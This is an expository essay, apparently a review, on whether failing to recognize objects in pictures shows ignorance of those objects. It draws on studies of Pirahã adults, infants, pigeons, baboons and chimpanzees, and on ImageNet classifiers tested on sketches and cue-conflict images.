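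The Pirahã's high scores on photographs show that they understood the instructions and could recognize photographs of familiar things. When one photograph showed a man some of them knew, several participants said his name without being asked. To test whether the Americans could have scored well by pointing to the same spot on both cards without seeing anything in the blotches, Yoon and colleagues cropped the two pictures differently, so that the pictured eye was in a different place on each card. Ten more Stanford students still succeeded on 94.2% of these trials.

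The images may have been harder for the Pirahã from the start, so the researchers looked at the two that the Pirahã most often recognized unaided. Participants who had missed these at first recognized the subject in only one of four trials when the photograph was beside the image. American adults in a pilot study scored 93% even on the five images they found hardest. But four trials are very few, and the choice of images favoured the Americans. The experimenters had adjusted each image until they themselves found it hard to recognize before seeing the photograph and easy afterwards, so a perfect score from people with a similar background is less surprising than it looks.

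American children struggle similarly. Yoon and colleagues (2011) asked children to mark matching parts of a two-tone image and a photograph, and they did badly even though an experimenter told them on every trial that both showed the same thing. They did almost perfectly with other pairs of pictures that were easy to recognize. The Pirahã adults had similar trouble despite their mature visual systems, so the children's trouble may not come from immaturity. Yoon and colleagues suggest that cultures full of pictures teach a "perceptual literacy", including the ability to impose the structure of one picture on another. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The two groups also differ in schooling, technology and much else, so comparing them can't show that experience with pictures caused the difference.

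The Pirahã had been told, as clearly as gestures and a single word allowed, what the two-tone image stood for, but most of the time they still couldn't see it. Knowing that a picture represents something is therefore not enough to recognize what it represents.

### Infants who grasp at photographs

Infants seem to show the reverse combination. They recognize what is in a photograph early, but act as if they had not grasped that it is a picture. In a study that Zhu and colleagues review, five-month-olds became familiar with a real doll and then saw photographs of that doll and a new one. They looked longer at the new doll, so they must have recognized something about the first doll's appearance in its photograph. A much older child can still treat a picture as the object it shows. Ganea (2018), in *Toddlers' referential understanding of pictures*, repeats the psychologist Josef Perner's report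 that his 16-month-old son tried to step into a picture of a shoe.

Nine-month-olds who try to pluck toys off a page do so most with colour photographs, less with cartoons and least with black-and-white line drawings. Infants who mistook the pictures for toys would show this order, because a photograph looks most like a toy. But so would infants who knew they were looking at pictures and couldn't stop themselves from grasping, because a more realistic picture would tempt them more. Infants may also grasp less at line drawings because they don't recognize what the lines show. The order therefore doesn't show whether the infants lack an understanding of reference or only lack self-control.

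Other behaviour doesn't settle whether young infants understand pictures either. Newborns can tell a photograph from an object, but noticing that difference is easier than understanding that the photograph stands for the object. By 19 months, children point at pictured toys instead of grasping at them, which seems to reflect a change in understanding, but infants generally start pointing at about 12 months, so a nine-month-old who understood pictures couldn't yet show it by pointing. Zhu and colleagues reply that nine-month-olds could try to pick up the whole photograph, but don't. They conclude that there is at least no positive evidence that infants of that age understand pictures as referring to objects.

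Eight Beng infants from low-income families in Côte d'Ivoire, aged eight to 18 months, also grasped at colour photographs of toys. This suggests that recognizing photographs takes little experience with them, though eight infants are too few to show how widely this holds.

Infants can also use what they learn from a picture. The Society for Research in Child Development summarizes an experiment in which nine-month-olds briefly saw a photograph of a toy. When the researchers hid that toy and a new one in opaque containers, the infants reached more often for the toy from the photograph. Black-and-white photographs had the same effect as colour ones. The photograph strengthened the infants' memory of the real toy, but it could have done so by making the toy familiar, even if the infants didn't understand that the photograph showed that toy.

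### Learning a word from a picture

In the usual test of reference for older children, researchers teach a child a new word from a picture, then ask the child to choose between that picture and the real object. Preissler and Carey taught American toddlers aged 18 and 24 months the word "whisk" from a line drawing. When asked for the whisk, all but one child across four experiments chose the real whisk, either alone or with the drawing. When another team used colour photographs of unfamiliar objects with children aged 15 to 24 months, about 75% chose the object or both, and about 25% chose only the photograph.

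The main pattern in Zhu and colleagues' review, based on results like these, is that children recognize realistic pictures more easily than line drawings but find it harder to treat the realistic ones as standing for something. Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that people have to notice that something is a picture to understand it as one, and a good photograph makes that harder. The whisk and photograph experiments differed in more than the type of picture, and few studies have compared types directly. A toddler may also find a real whisk more interesting than a few black lines.

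Most of this evidence comes from places where children see pictures every day. *The Role of Symbol-Based Experience in Early Learning and Transfer From Pictures* (Walker, Walker and Ganea, 2013) reports experiments with infants and toddlers in a rural Tanzanian village who had no experience of pictures. In one experiment, an adult looked through a picture book with the child and named an unfamiliar object in a photograph. In another, the adult named a real object. Children aged 15 to 29 months learned the word from the object but not from the photograph. They learned and generalized words from objects much as Western infants do, so they could handle both the new word and the testing procedure. By 31 to 38 months, children in the village could learn from photographs too.

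The result doesn't show that the younger children failed to recognize what was in the photograph. A child who has never shared a picture book may not know that when an adult looks at a page and names something, the word refers to the thing in the picture. The child could learn this custom from a few weeks of looking at picture books with an adult.

Zhu, Pitchik and colleagues used cartoons to study two-year-olds in urban and rural western Kenya. When asked for the thing whose name they had just learned, about 70% of the toddlers in both communities chose only the cartoon. In the city of Kisumu, toddlers who had looked at picture books with their caregivers more often in the past week did better at learning the word. This fits the idea that picture books help, but it is only a correlation, and families who read with their children may differ in other ways.

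A toddler who chooses only the cartoon may still understand reference. The child may not have noticed that the cartoon and the object look alike, and so had no reason to extend the word to the object. Or the child may have learned that the word goes with that card and answered accordingly. *When and how do toddlers in rural Western Kenya understand the referential nature of pictures?* reports an earlier experiment in which only half the toddlers learned the word, and those who did chose between picture and object at random. A child's choice of the object shows that the child can recognize it from the picture, but choosing only the picture doesn't show whether the child recognized the object or understood reference.

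### What a failed drawing reveals about the viewer

Testing the same knowledge without pictures is the most direct way to find out whether a failure reflects a missing concept. Researchers did this in rural India, Peru and Canada with a test of whether preschoolers understand that someone can believe something false. The Indian and Peruvian children did about as well as the Canadians when the experimenters acted out the story with objects, but worse when they told it with line drawings. An examiner who used only the drawings would have wrongly concluded that these children were behind in understanding other minds.

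Vocabulary tests can mislead in the same way. In *Investigating the validity of picture-based assessments across cultures and contexts*, Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues (2025) tested 192 children aged two to seven in Mombasa County, Kenya, during their first month of formal schooling. The children identified more words when choosing among objects than among cartoons, while toddlers in Berkeley, California, did equally well with both. According to Zhu and colleagues, urban Zambian children copied patterns more accurately in wire than on paper, while urban British children were more accurate on paper. Each group did better in the medium it presumably knew best, so neither test alone would have fairly measured both groups' understanding of patterns.

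Sometimes children do worse with drawings because the drawings are badly chosen. Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating children's performance on object- and picture-based vocabulary assessments in global contexts*, gave 128 children aged three to seven in Kisumu a Swahili vocabulary test with objects, photographs, cartoons and line drawings. The children did equally well with the first three and worse with line drawings. But line drawings had the lowest scores for only six of the 16 words, with very low scores for "book", "button" and "fork", and when the researchers allowed the effect to vary from word to word, they no longer found a reliable difference. The gap was also wider among the older children, though we would expect it to shrink with more time at school if inexperience were the whole explanation. A few badly chosen drawings are a likelier cause of the gap.

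Yoon and colleagues knew independently that the Pirahã were familiar with the animals and people in the pictures, so their results allow a rough estimate of how much failing to recognize a picture shows about whether the viewer knows the thing. Suppose an examiner didn't know this, gave even odds that a viewer knew the thing shown, and assumed that a viewer who didn't would fail 95% of the time. Those two figures are invented, but Yoon and colleagues measured the failure rates in the table.

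| Viewer and picture | Failure rate | Probability that the viewer knows the thing, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pirahã adult, photograph | 9.7% | 0.09 |
| Stanford adult, two-tone image alone | 27.5% | 0.22 |
| Pirahã adult, two-tone image alone | 77.5% | 0.45 |

A Pirahã adult's failure to recognize a photograph would be good evidence of ignorance, but failure with a two-tone image should leave the examiner's estimate close to even odds. The examiner also needs the failure rate for people with similar experience of pictures. Applying the Stanford failure rate to the Pirahã would cut the estimated probability that experienced hunters knew their own prey to 0.22. Engineers who test a classifier on sketches have a harder problem because, without separate proof that it has the concept, they can't measure how often a program with the concept would fail.

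## Animals shown photographs, drawings and cartoons

Experimenters can largely control what a pigeon sees from the day it hatches, whereas the parents of the boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study could not keep him from seeing billboards. Researchers can therefore show the same pictures to birds that know the real thing and to birds that don't. But animals can't explain their answers. They peck, grab or touch a screen, usually for food, and researchers have to infer what they took the picture to be.

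The psychologist Joël Fagot distinguished three ways an animal may process a picture: as a pattern unrelated to the object (independence), as the object itself (confusion), or as equivalent to the object yet distinct from it (equivalence). Only equivalence involves anything like reference. But an animal that sees no connection between a picture and an object can still seem to recognize the object. Grabner (2010) explains in *Influence of Familiarity with a Category on Picture-Object Recognition in Pigeons* that an animal may treat the two alike just because one characteristic patch appears in both.

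### Baboons that ate the picture

Parron, Call and Fagot (2008), in *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons*, tested 55 baboons that had never seen a picture. They trained the baboons to grasp a slice of banana rather than a pebble, then offered three new pairs, each twice.

| Choice | If pictures meant nothing to the baboons | If they took the picture for a banana | What they did |
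|---|---|---|---|
| Banana slice or its picture | Take the slice | Take either | Took the slice |
| Picture of banana or real pebble | Perhaps take the picture, to avoid the pebble | Take the picture and eat it | Preferred the picture and often ate it |
| Picture of banana or picture of pebble | Take either | Take the picture of banana and eat it | Preferred the picture of banana and often ate it |

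The third pair rules out independence. A baboon that had only learned to leave pebbles alone might take the picture in the second pair, but would have no reason to prefer one picture to the other in the third. Because the baboons were inexperienced, earlier learning about pictures can't explain their choices either. The design can't rule out a response to a surface feature such as colour, since a baboon that has just been eating banana might be attracted to anything of the same colour.

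With the first pair, the baboons could tell the banana slice from its picture, which seems to count against their having confused the two, but they may have taken both for banana and chosen the better piece. Infants who grasp at pictured toys raise a similar question, though poor self-control explains grasping at a picture more easily than eating one. Parron and colleagues also tested four gorillas and seven chimpanzees, but describe those data as preliminary.

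To rule out the possibility that animals confuse a picture with the object it shows, an experimenter has to show that they can respond alike to both and can also tell them apart. Shigeru Watanabe tried this in 1997 with two groups of pigeons. One group learned to sort real objects and photographs into food and non-food. The other learned to separate the real objects from the photographs. Both groups applied their rule to new items, and Watanabe concluded that pigeons can recognize pictures as representations. However, no bird had to learn both rules. Dittrich et al. (2010) also repeat an objection from Spetch and Friedman that the first group might have sorted the items by colour alone.

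### Charlie Brown in pieces

A pigeon may recognize a drawing from its separate parts, however they are arranged. In 1980 John Cerella trained pigeons to distinguish drawings of Charlie Brown from drawings of other characters in the comic strip *Peanuts*. He then rearranged Charlie Brown's head, torso and legs, and the birds responded to the scrambled figures as they had to the intact ones. Cerella concluded that pigeons are insensitive to a figure's overall organization.

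That conclusion goes further than the result, which shows that the parts were enough for this task, but not that the birds couldn't perceive the arrangement. A person would probably name a scrambled Charlie Brown too, while noticing that his parts were in the wrong places.

Later experiments showed that pigeons can perceive how the parts of a picture are arranged. Wasserman, Kirkpatrick-Steger and colleagues (1993), in *Pigeons Are Sensitive to the Spatial Organization of Complex Visual Stimuli*, trained pigeons on line drawings of four objects: a watering can, an iron, a desk lamp and a sailboat. The birds identified more than 80% of the intact drawings correctly, against 25% for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled the parts, but stayed above chance, so the birds were using both the parts and their arrangement. Pigeons could also learn to distinguish four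 arrangements of the same parts. Watanabe's later work suggests that the type of picture matters, because his pigeons still recognized scrambled cartoons but not scrambled photographs. Cartoonists give characters distinctive parts, so Cerella's birds may have recognized Charlie Brown by his zigzag shirt alone.

Sensitivity to arrangement still doesn't show that an animal recognizes the object. Weisman and Spetch, in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, point out that laboratory pigeons have probably never seen an iron or a sailboat. Scrambling made the drawings harder for these birds even though they probably didn't connect them with real objects. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that a bird has learned a complicated flat pattern.

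### Missing heads and hands

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed in 1964 that pigeons can also learn to peck at photographs that contain people. Their birds then sorted new photographs correctly, but these shared features with the old ones. Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber (2006) therefore devised a test using body parts that their pigeons had never seen in a training picture.

Aust and Huber worked with ten pigeons that saw keepers, students or visitors almost every day. Five birds learned to peck at photographs of people without hands, and the other five at photographs of people without heads. The birds got no reward for pecking at photographs without people. Aust and Huber then showed all ten birds isolated heads, isolated hands and patches of human skin in arbitrary shapes.

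A bird trained on pictures of headless people can't recognize a head by remembering those pictures. It has seen heads only on living people, attached to bodies like those in the photographs. If it treats a photograph of an isolated head as part of a person, it must be using what it knows about living people, which requires connecting the photographed bodies with those people and the photographed head with their heads. A bird that merely pecks at anything with the colour and texture of skin should respond just as much to the arbitrary patches.

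Grabner reprints the results. The table gives each bird's pecking rate relative to its session average, so a figure above 1 means the birds treated the pictures more like pictures of people than like the rest.

| Picture | Trained without hands | Trained without heads | All ten birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs without people | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| New photographs of incomplete people | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
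| Isolated part seen in training | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Isolated part missing from training | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Patch of skin | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Nine of the ten birds pecked more at the missing part than at the skin, and the tenth did the reverse. If each bird had been equally likely to peck more at either one, at least nine would favour the missing part in only about one in 93 experiments. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the nine birds individually, but two of those seven have identical figures in three comparisons, so one set may be a copying error.

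### Could skin colour still carry over?

Skin colour and texture probably explain part of the response to the missing parts. The skin patches drew more pecks than photographs without people, by 0.91 to 0.76. That is about 40% of the increase that the missing parts produced, so most of the effect remains after subtracting it. Grabner reports Aust and Huber's view that features such as skin colour played at most an accessory role. But the patches control only for colour and texture. A bird trained on headless people might peck at a head because the head's rounded outline resembles a shoulder or a knee, even if the bird knows nothing about heads. Aust and Huber also tested distorted versions of the missing parts, and according to Weisman and Spetch the birds responded less to these than to the real ones. That makes a vague resemblance a less likely explanation, though distorting a head also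 changes its outline.

In a follow-up study, Aust and Huber answered the objection more directly by comparing pigeons that had extensive experience of people with pigeons that had never seen a human head. They again trained some birds from each background on pictures of people without heads and others on pictures of people without hands. Three of the four groups preferred the missing parts. The birds that had never seen a head, in life or in training, showed no reliable preference for heads over skin. If outline or colour had been enough, these birds could have used it too, because they saw the same kinds of pictures.

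However, the inexperienced group trained on pictures without heads contained only five birds, and the experienced group only four, so a real preference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The two sets of pigeons also differed in age and in which experiments they had been in before. Aust and Huber think this mattered little, because the two sets showed no general difference in performance. They had no birds that had never seen hands, because keepers use their hands to clean the cages and check the nests. Weisman and Spetch, who are critical of most research with pictures, call the two studies the best evidence so far that pigeons can see pictures of people as representations of people.

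Grabner tried a similar test with snails, which her eight pigeons did not know. She removed the shells from one group's training pictures and the heads from the other's. Two birds failed to learn the task in 100 sessions, and only two of the remaining six could reliably sort new photographs. Neither of those two responded differently to the part missing from its training pictures than to patches of snail skin. The birds may have needed experience of living snails, or the snails may simply have been hard to see. One of the two didn't respond reliably more even to parts it had seen in training. Grabner accepts that perceptual difficulty may explain much of the result.

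Passing the missing-part test rules out independence, but not confusion or equivalence. Grabner notes that a pigeon could have learned which parts of a person go together and applied this to photographs without understanding that photographs stand for anything. Passing is therefore evidence that the pigeon knows about whole people, but little evidence that it understands that the photographs represent them.

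### Chimpanzees and line drawings

Close and Call (2014), in *From colour photographs to black-and-white line drawings*, removed information from pictures in stages. They tested two adolescent chimpanzees, Alex and Alexandra, and two adults, Trudi and Fifi, at Leipzig Zoo. On each trial, a touch screen showed pictures of a tree and a flower, and touching the tree earned food. The chimpanzees trained on ten photographs of trees and ten of flowers until they chose the tree at least 80% of the time in two consecutive sessions.

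Close and Call then tested the chimpanzees with new photographs and with coloured and black-and-white sketches made by applying Photoshop filters to photographs. Remembering individual pictures could not explain success with new photographs, and colour could not explain success with black-and-white sketches. The filters kept the photographs' shading, so the chimpanzees could still have used shading as a cue. They also continued to earn food for correct choices, so later successes could have come from learning during the test. Close and Call therefore used only the first 20 trials of each type to measure transfer.

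Alex scored at least 80% on every type of picture. Fifi did well on everything except black-and-white sketches of unfamiliar photographs, where she scored 55%. Alexandra was reliably above chance only on new photographs and on coloured sketches of photographs she already knew. Trudi's scores are hard to interpret, because she averaged only 60% even on photographs from her training.

None of the four transferred their learning to real line drawings, which have no shading. People identified the drawn trees almost perfectly, but no chimpanzee was above chance in the first 20 trials. The adolescents took 220 and 200 trials to learn to sort the drawings. After 400 trials, Trudi scored 60% and Fifi scored 50%, which is chance. When the adolescents saw a second set of drawings, Alex started no better than he had with the first, and Alexandra scored 75% on the first 20 trials but only 50% on the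 next 20. Close and Call think the adolescents had probably memorized the first set and become better at perceiving such drawings, without forming a category that covered new ones.

Alex's score was 35 percentage points lower on the first line drawings than on the black-and-white sketches. He may have been relying on shading, but the line drawings also showed different trees, and their style was different and sometimes somewhat abstract. His earlier success was evidence that he could sort trees without colour, but it did not predict how he would do without shading.

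The difference between adolescents and adults is also hard to explain. In 2007, Masayuki Tanaka found that two of three juvenile chimpanzees transferred from photographs to line drawings while no adult did, and he proposed a critical period in childhood for learning about pictures. But young primates also see better and learn more flexibly than adults. The adolescents, Alex and Alexandra, also had the advantage of having worked with nine black-and-white sketches of a person about a year before the study. With two animals in each age group, Close and Call could not separate these explanations.

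Results with line drawings are mixed for other animals too. Close and Call cite a 1976 study in which pigeons treated photographs and silhouettes, but not line drawings, as equivalent to solid objects. Hochberg, who had tested the boy, reported with Zimmerman in 1971 that rhesus macaques could match line drawings to objects. Even if chimpanzees have more trouble with drawings than people do, we can infer little from the failure in Leipzig about what they know of trees. The Leipzig chimpanzees had learned which pictures to touch for food, and could have done so without connecting the photographs with real trees.

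### Animals that know more than they show with pictures

Several experiments tested the same knowledge with and without pictures. In the first, only one of six pigeons learned to distinguish slides of two other pigeons. Yet after the researchers got pigeons used to some live birds, the pigeons readily noticed when a new one was introduced. Pigeons studied by Dittrich et al. could identify individual people but showed no sign of recognizing them in photographs. Another team found that learning to search for food near landmarks in a real room did not transfer to searching in pictures of that room, or the reverse.

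Photographs may not look much like the real thing to a pigeon. According to Weisman and Spetch, birds have at least four types of colour-sensing cell, compared with three in people, and they see ultraviolet light. Screens mix colours to suit human eyes, and a pigeon standing close enough to peck at one may see the image out of focus. Delius, Emmerton and colleagues, in *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, also doubt that researchers can assume pigeons recognize what a picture shows. A pigeon that fails to recognize something in a picture may therefore still know the thing itself, like the Pirahã adults who did not recognize familiar animals in two-tone images.

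Experiments with solid objects can reveal whether animals connect pictures with the things they show. Spetch and Friedman trained pigeons to choose between objects, or between pictures of them, and then switched the birds from objects to pictures or from pictures to objects. They kept rewarding the same item for one group and reversed the reward for the other. The two groups performed differently after the switch, which they would not have done if the birds saw no connection between the pictures and the objects. However, birds that confused the pictures with the objects would have behaved the same way.

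Natural behaviour can provide similar evidence. Female Japanese quail preferred a live male more after watching a video of him mating, but not after watching him stand alone or watching a different male mate. The females had to identify the particular male, so they can't have been responding only to a simple trigger, as herring gull chicks do when they peck at a red patch on a cardboard beak.

Responses to pictured companions are harder to interpret. Morton, Brosnan and colleagues, who tested capuchin monkeys, warn in *Using photographs to study animal social cognition and behaviour* that researchers rarely compare such responses with responses to the same companions in the flesh. In *Changing the way animal social cognition is measured*, Moran and Morton (2017) give the example of an employee who might stop checking private email when the boss is present, but not when a photograph of the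 boss is. The employee recognizes the boss in the photograph but knows that a photograph can't see the screen. A capuchin that ignores a photograph of a dominant companion may likewise have understood that it was only a picture, or may have failed to recognize the companion.

### Applying the tests to other learners

Engineers can scramble the parts of a dog in a sketch and check whether a program still outputs "dog". If its accuracy hardly changes, the separate parts are enough for it to recognize the dog, and a network that relies on texture should get the same result. If its accuracy drops, the program uses the arrangement of the parts. As with the pigeons and the sailboat, though, a drop doesn't show that the program has learned anything about the object beyond the pattern in the drawing.

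Testing a learner on parts missing from its training takes more planning. Aust and Huber's pigeons could recognize a head missing from their training because they had learned about heads elsewhere. A network trained only on headless dogs would be like the pigeons that had never seen a head, so its failure to recognize one would reveal little about what it had learned. Engineers should start with a network that has already learned about whole dogs, teach it a new response using only headless ones, and then test that response on isolated heads and patches of fur. They should also train a second network the same way but without heads at any stage of training. The second network's success rate would directly estimate P(transfer | no concept), at least for the knowledge that heads belong to dogs.

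## Image classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches

For years, image classifiers were usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction given to ImageNet's annotators: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A classifier trained on ImageNet has therefore been trained on almost no drawings before it is tested on sketches. A few classes, such as "triceratops", do contain many renditions, presumably because there are no photographs of the living animal.

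Researchers ran most of the experiments on these classifiers between 2018 and 2023. The classifiers are now dated, because today's leading models learn from far larger web collections that include drawings, and usually from text as well. But results from ImageNet classifiers still show what a network can learn about drawings from photographs alone.

### How texture can be enough

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to make the correct labels more probable, and it does not favour shape over fur, feathers or any other clue that works. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets to test how well a network can classify images using local clues alone. The most restricted BagNet processes a picture in squares of only 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts to each other, such as a dog's ears and tail.

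*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that this BagNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs. A BagNet using squares of 33 by 33 pixels reached 86.4%, and ResNet-50, a standard network that can use the whole picture, reached 92.9%. Like Cerella's pigeons, which recognized Charlie Brown in pieces, the BagNets succeeded without the overall arrangement. These results show that local patches can be enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but they don't show that ordinary networks depend on them.

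### A cat in an elephant's skin

To find out what ordinary networks use to recognize objects, Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by filling objects in with black or reducing them to edges. The networks did much worse than people, but that might have been only because such pictures were unlike any in their training. The researchers therefore made pictures that kept the look of natural images but contained contradictory clues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant.

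Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on the object, with no hint about whether shape or texture mattered. Every network had correctly classified all the original pictures, including the cat before its fur was replaced with elephant skin.

The usual score for this test is

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

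where N(shape) is the number of answers that match the picture's shape and N(texture) the number that match its texture.

| Viewer | Share of shape choices |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. If a network gave 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 880 others, its shape bias would be 75%, although it recognized the shape in fewer than a quarter of the pictures.

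Later work found other problems with the test. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole picture and the shape only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining them to use shape did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures whose supposed texture still contains outlines from its source. Some of the original textures were rows of whole objects, such as bottles, so a network that answered "bottle" may have been responding to many small bottle shapes. The gap between people and networks is too wide for these flaws to explain easily, but the percentages are only approximate.

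The preference for texture came from the training pictures, not the networks' design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 classified pictures by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Small patches were no longer enough to identify the label. The most restricted BagNet, which uses only small patches, had the correct label in its top five for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

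Other training methods besides repainting can make a network rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image classifier. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports greater reliance on shape when training imitates the way human sight develops. The claim that networks see texture and people see shape was a fair summary of the standard classifiers of 2018, but it doesn't hold for all neural networks.

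### From photographs to renditions

Two image collections test whether learning from photographs transfers to renditions. One is ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept only black-and-white results, deleted the wrong ones by hand, and added flipped and rotated copies where a class had too few, for a total of 50,000 pictures. AlexNet, trained on photographs, labelled 12.0% of them correctly. Guessing would have given 0.1%, so a little of what it learned from photographs had transferred.

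Some of AlexNet's mistakes suggest that it was still using local patterns. It labelled a drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop, a tricycle as a safety pin and a stethoscope as a hook. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hound's fur looked like the head of a mop, and that part of the tricycle's frame looked like a pin. Removing colour and photographic texture from a picture doesn't force a network to use the overall shape, because pen strokes form local patterns too.

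Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, toys and sculptures. They also tested each network on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, so readers can see how much its accuracy drops on the renditions.

| Network and training | Photographs correct | Renditions correct |
|---|---|---|
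| ResNet-50, standard training | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| With about ten times as many labelled photographs | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| With photographs repainted in the styles of artworks | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| With two methods of distorting the training photographs | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% |

Training on ten times as many photographs hardly helped, but distorting the training photographs helped a good deal. Pre-training on about a billion Instagram pictures can also help, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions, such as drawings, which ImageNet excludes. The improvement may therefore come from training on those styles.

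Success on ImageNet-R doesn't show which features transferred, because a network could classify many of the images correctly using the same colours and textures it used for photographs. A painted strawberry is still red and covered in seeds, and a picture of a toy or sculpture has natural light and shading. ImageNet-Sketch removes colour, but it includes many detailed drawings.

Training a network on repainted pictures helps it recognize sketches, but it still gets most of them wrong, which suggests that texture is not the whole problem. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports ImageNet-Sketch accuracy of 10.3% for a standard AlexNet and 17.6% for one trained on repainted pictures.

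### What brief retraining recovered

Low scores on drawings could mean that a network has learned nothing from photographs that applies to drawings, or that it has learned something its final layers can't use. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) distinguished between these possibilities using photographs of 42 objects, together with careful line drawings and looser, distorted sketches of the same objects by a professional artist. People recruited online each saw only one kind of picture and typed a one-word name for each image.

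| Viewer | Photographs | Line drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16 trained on repainted ImageNet | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16 after fine-tuning on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

There were 42 pictures of each kind, so 2% is one sketch. The improvements on sketches in the last two rows were too small to be statistically reliable.

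Singer and colleagues measured which pairs of objects produced similar activity in each layer of VGG-16, first with photographs and then with drawings. The two patterns of similarity matched increasingly well up to the middle of the network, then diverged sharply towards the output. A copy of the network with random parameters also showed some of the early match, so the architecture accounted for part of that match. But the random copy showed no late divergence, which suggests that training on photographs caused the divergence.

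A simple program could still use the later layers' activity to tell drawings of man-made objects from drawings of natural ones. But a program that had learned the distinction from photographs did no better than chance on drawings, so the layers had encoded photographs and drawings differently.

Singer and colleagues then froze the early and middle layers and retrained only the later ones on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 drawings, compared with well over a million photographs in the original training set. Accuracy on line drawings rose from 14% to 79%. The frozen layers must already have held most of the information needed to classify the drawings, and only the later layers' mapping from that information to labels was wrong.

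Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task. By that test, VGG-16 was arguably capable of recognizing line drawings even when it got 86% of them wrong, though tuning on 51,000 labelled drawings is hard to call "a little". Its 79% score after retraining is much weaker evidence of a concept than the same score would have been before, because by then it had been trained on thousands of labelled drawings. The retrained network was still not good at sketches in general. Singer and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-Sketch contains too few loose, abstract sketches, or that recognizing those takes a different kind of processing.

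White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, found further signs that networks trained on photographs contain information about shape. His program arranged strokes of ink to produce the strongest possible response from a group of classifiers. A print made for "tick", the parasite, produced a stronger response in one network than any of ImageNet's 50 test photographs of ticks, although that network was not used to make the print. Twelve students then matched prints to labels without a mistake, which suggests that the shapes had some meaning for people too. However, the students had only four words to choose from, which is far easier than naming a print unaided, and White's drawing system limited what the program could draw.

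### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Two systems can have similar accuracy but recognize different pictures. Wang and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a penalty for relying on small patches, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 12.0% to 13.1%. Both versions recognized 5,025 of the same sketches, but another 1,098 were recognized only by the original and 1,617 only by the retrained version.

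Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared basis for recognition than shared successes. A clear sketch of a dog has one correct label, which a system can find from the outline, the fur pattern or the shape of the ears. Systems that use different clues will often succeed together, but they are less likely to fail on the same pictures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with a statistic called error consistency. If two viewers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

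c(expected) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares this with the observed share:

κ = (c(observed) − c(expected)) / (1 − c(expected))

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of a set of sketches correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the sketches and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same sketches.

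The three researchers compared people with 16 ImageNet networks on silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and line drawings that an edge detector had made from photographs. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. Agreement between people and networks was close to chance (κ near zero) for the line drawings and the cue-conflict pictures. Networks that did better on ImageNet did not agree more with people on the line drawings. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined later comparisons and confirmed that people agree more with each other than models do with people, but found too little data to rank individual models by how closely their errors match people's.

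A κ near zero is good evidence that two systems recognize things differently, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they recognize things the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the analogy of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that use different methods but always give the same output. κ also records only whether each answer was right, so if a person labels a sketched dog a wolf and a network labels it a mop, that counts as agreement.

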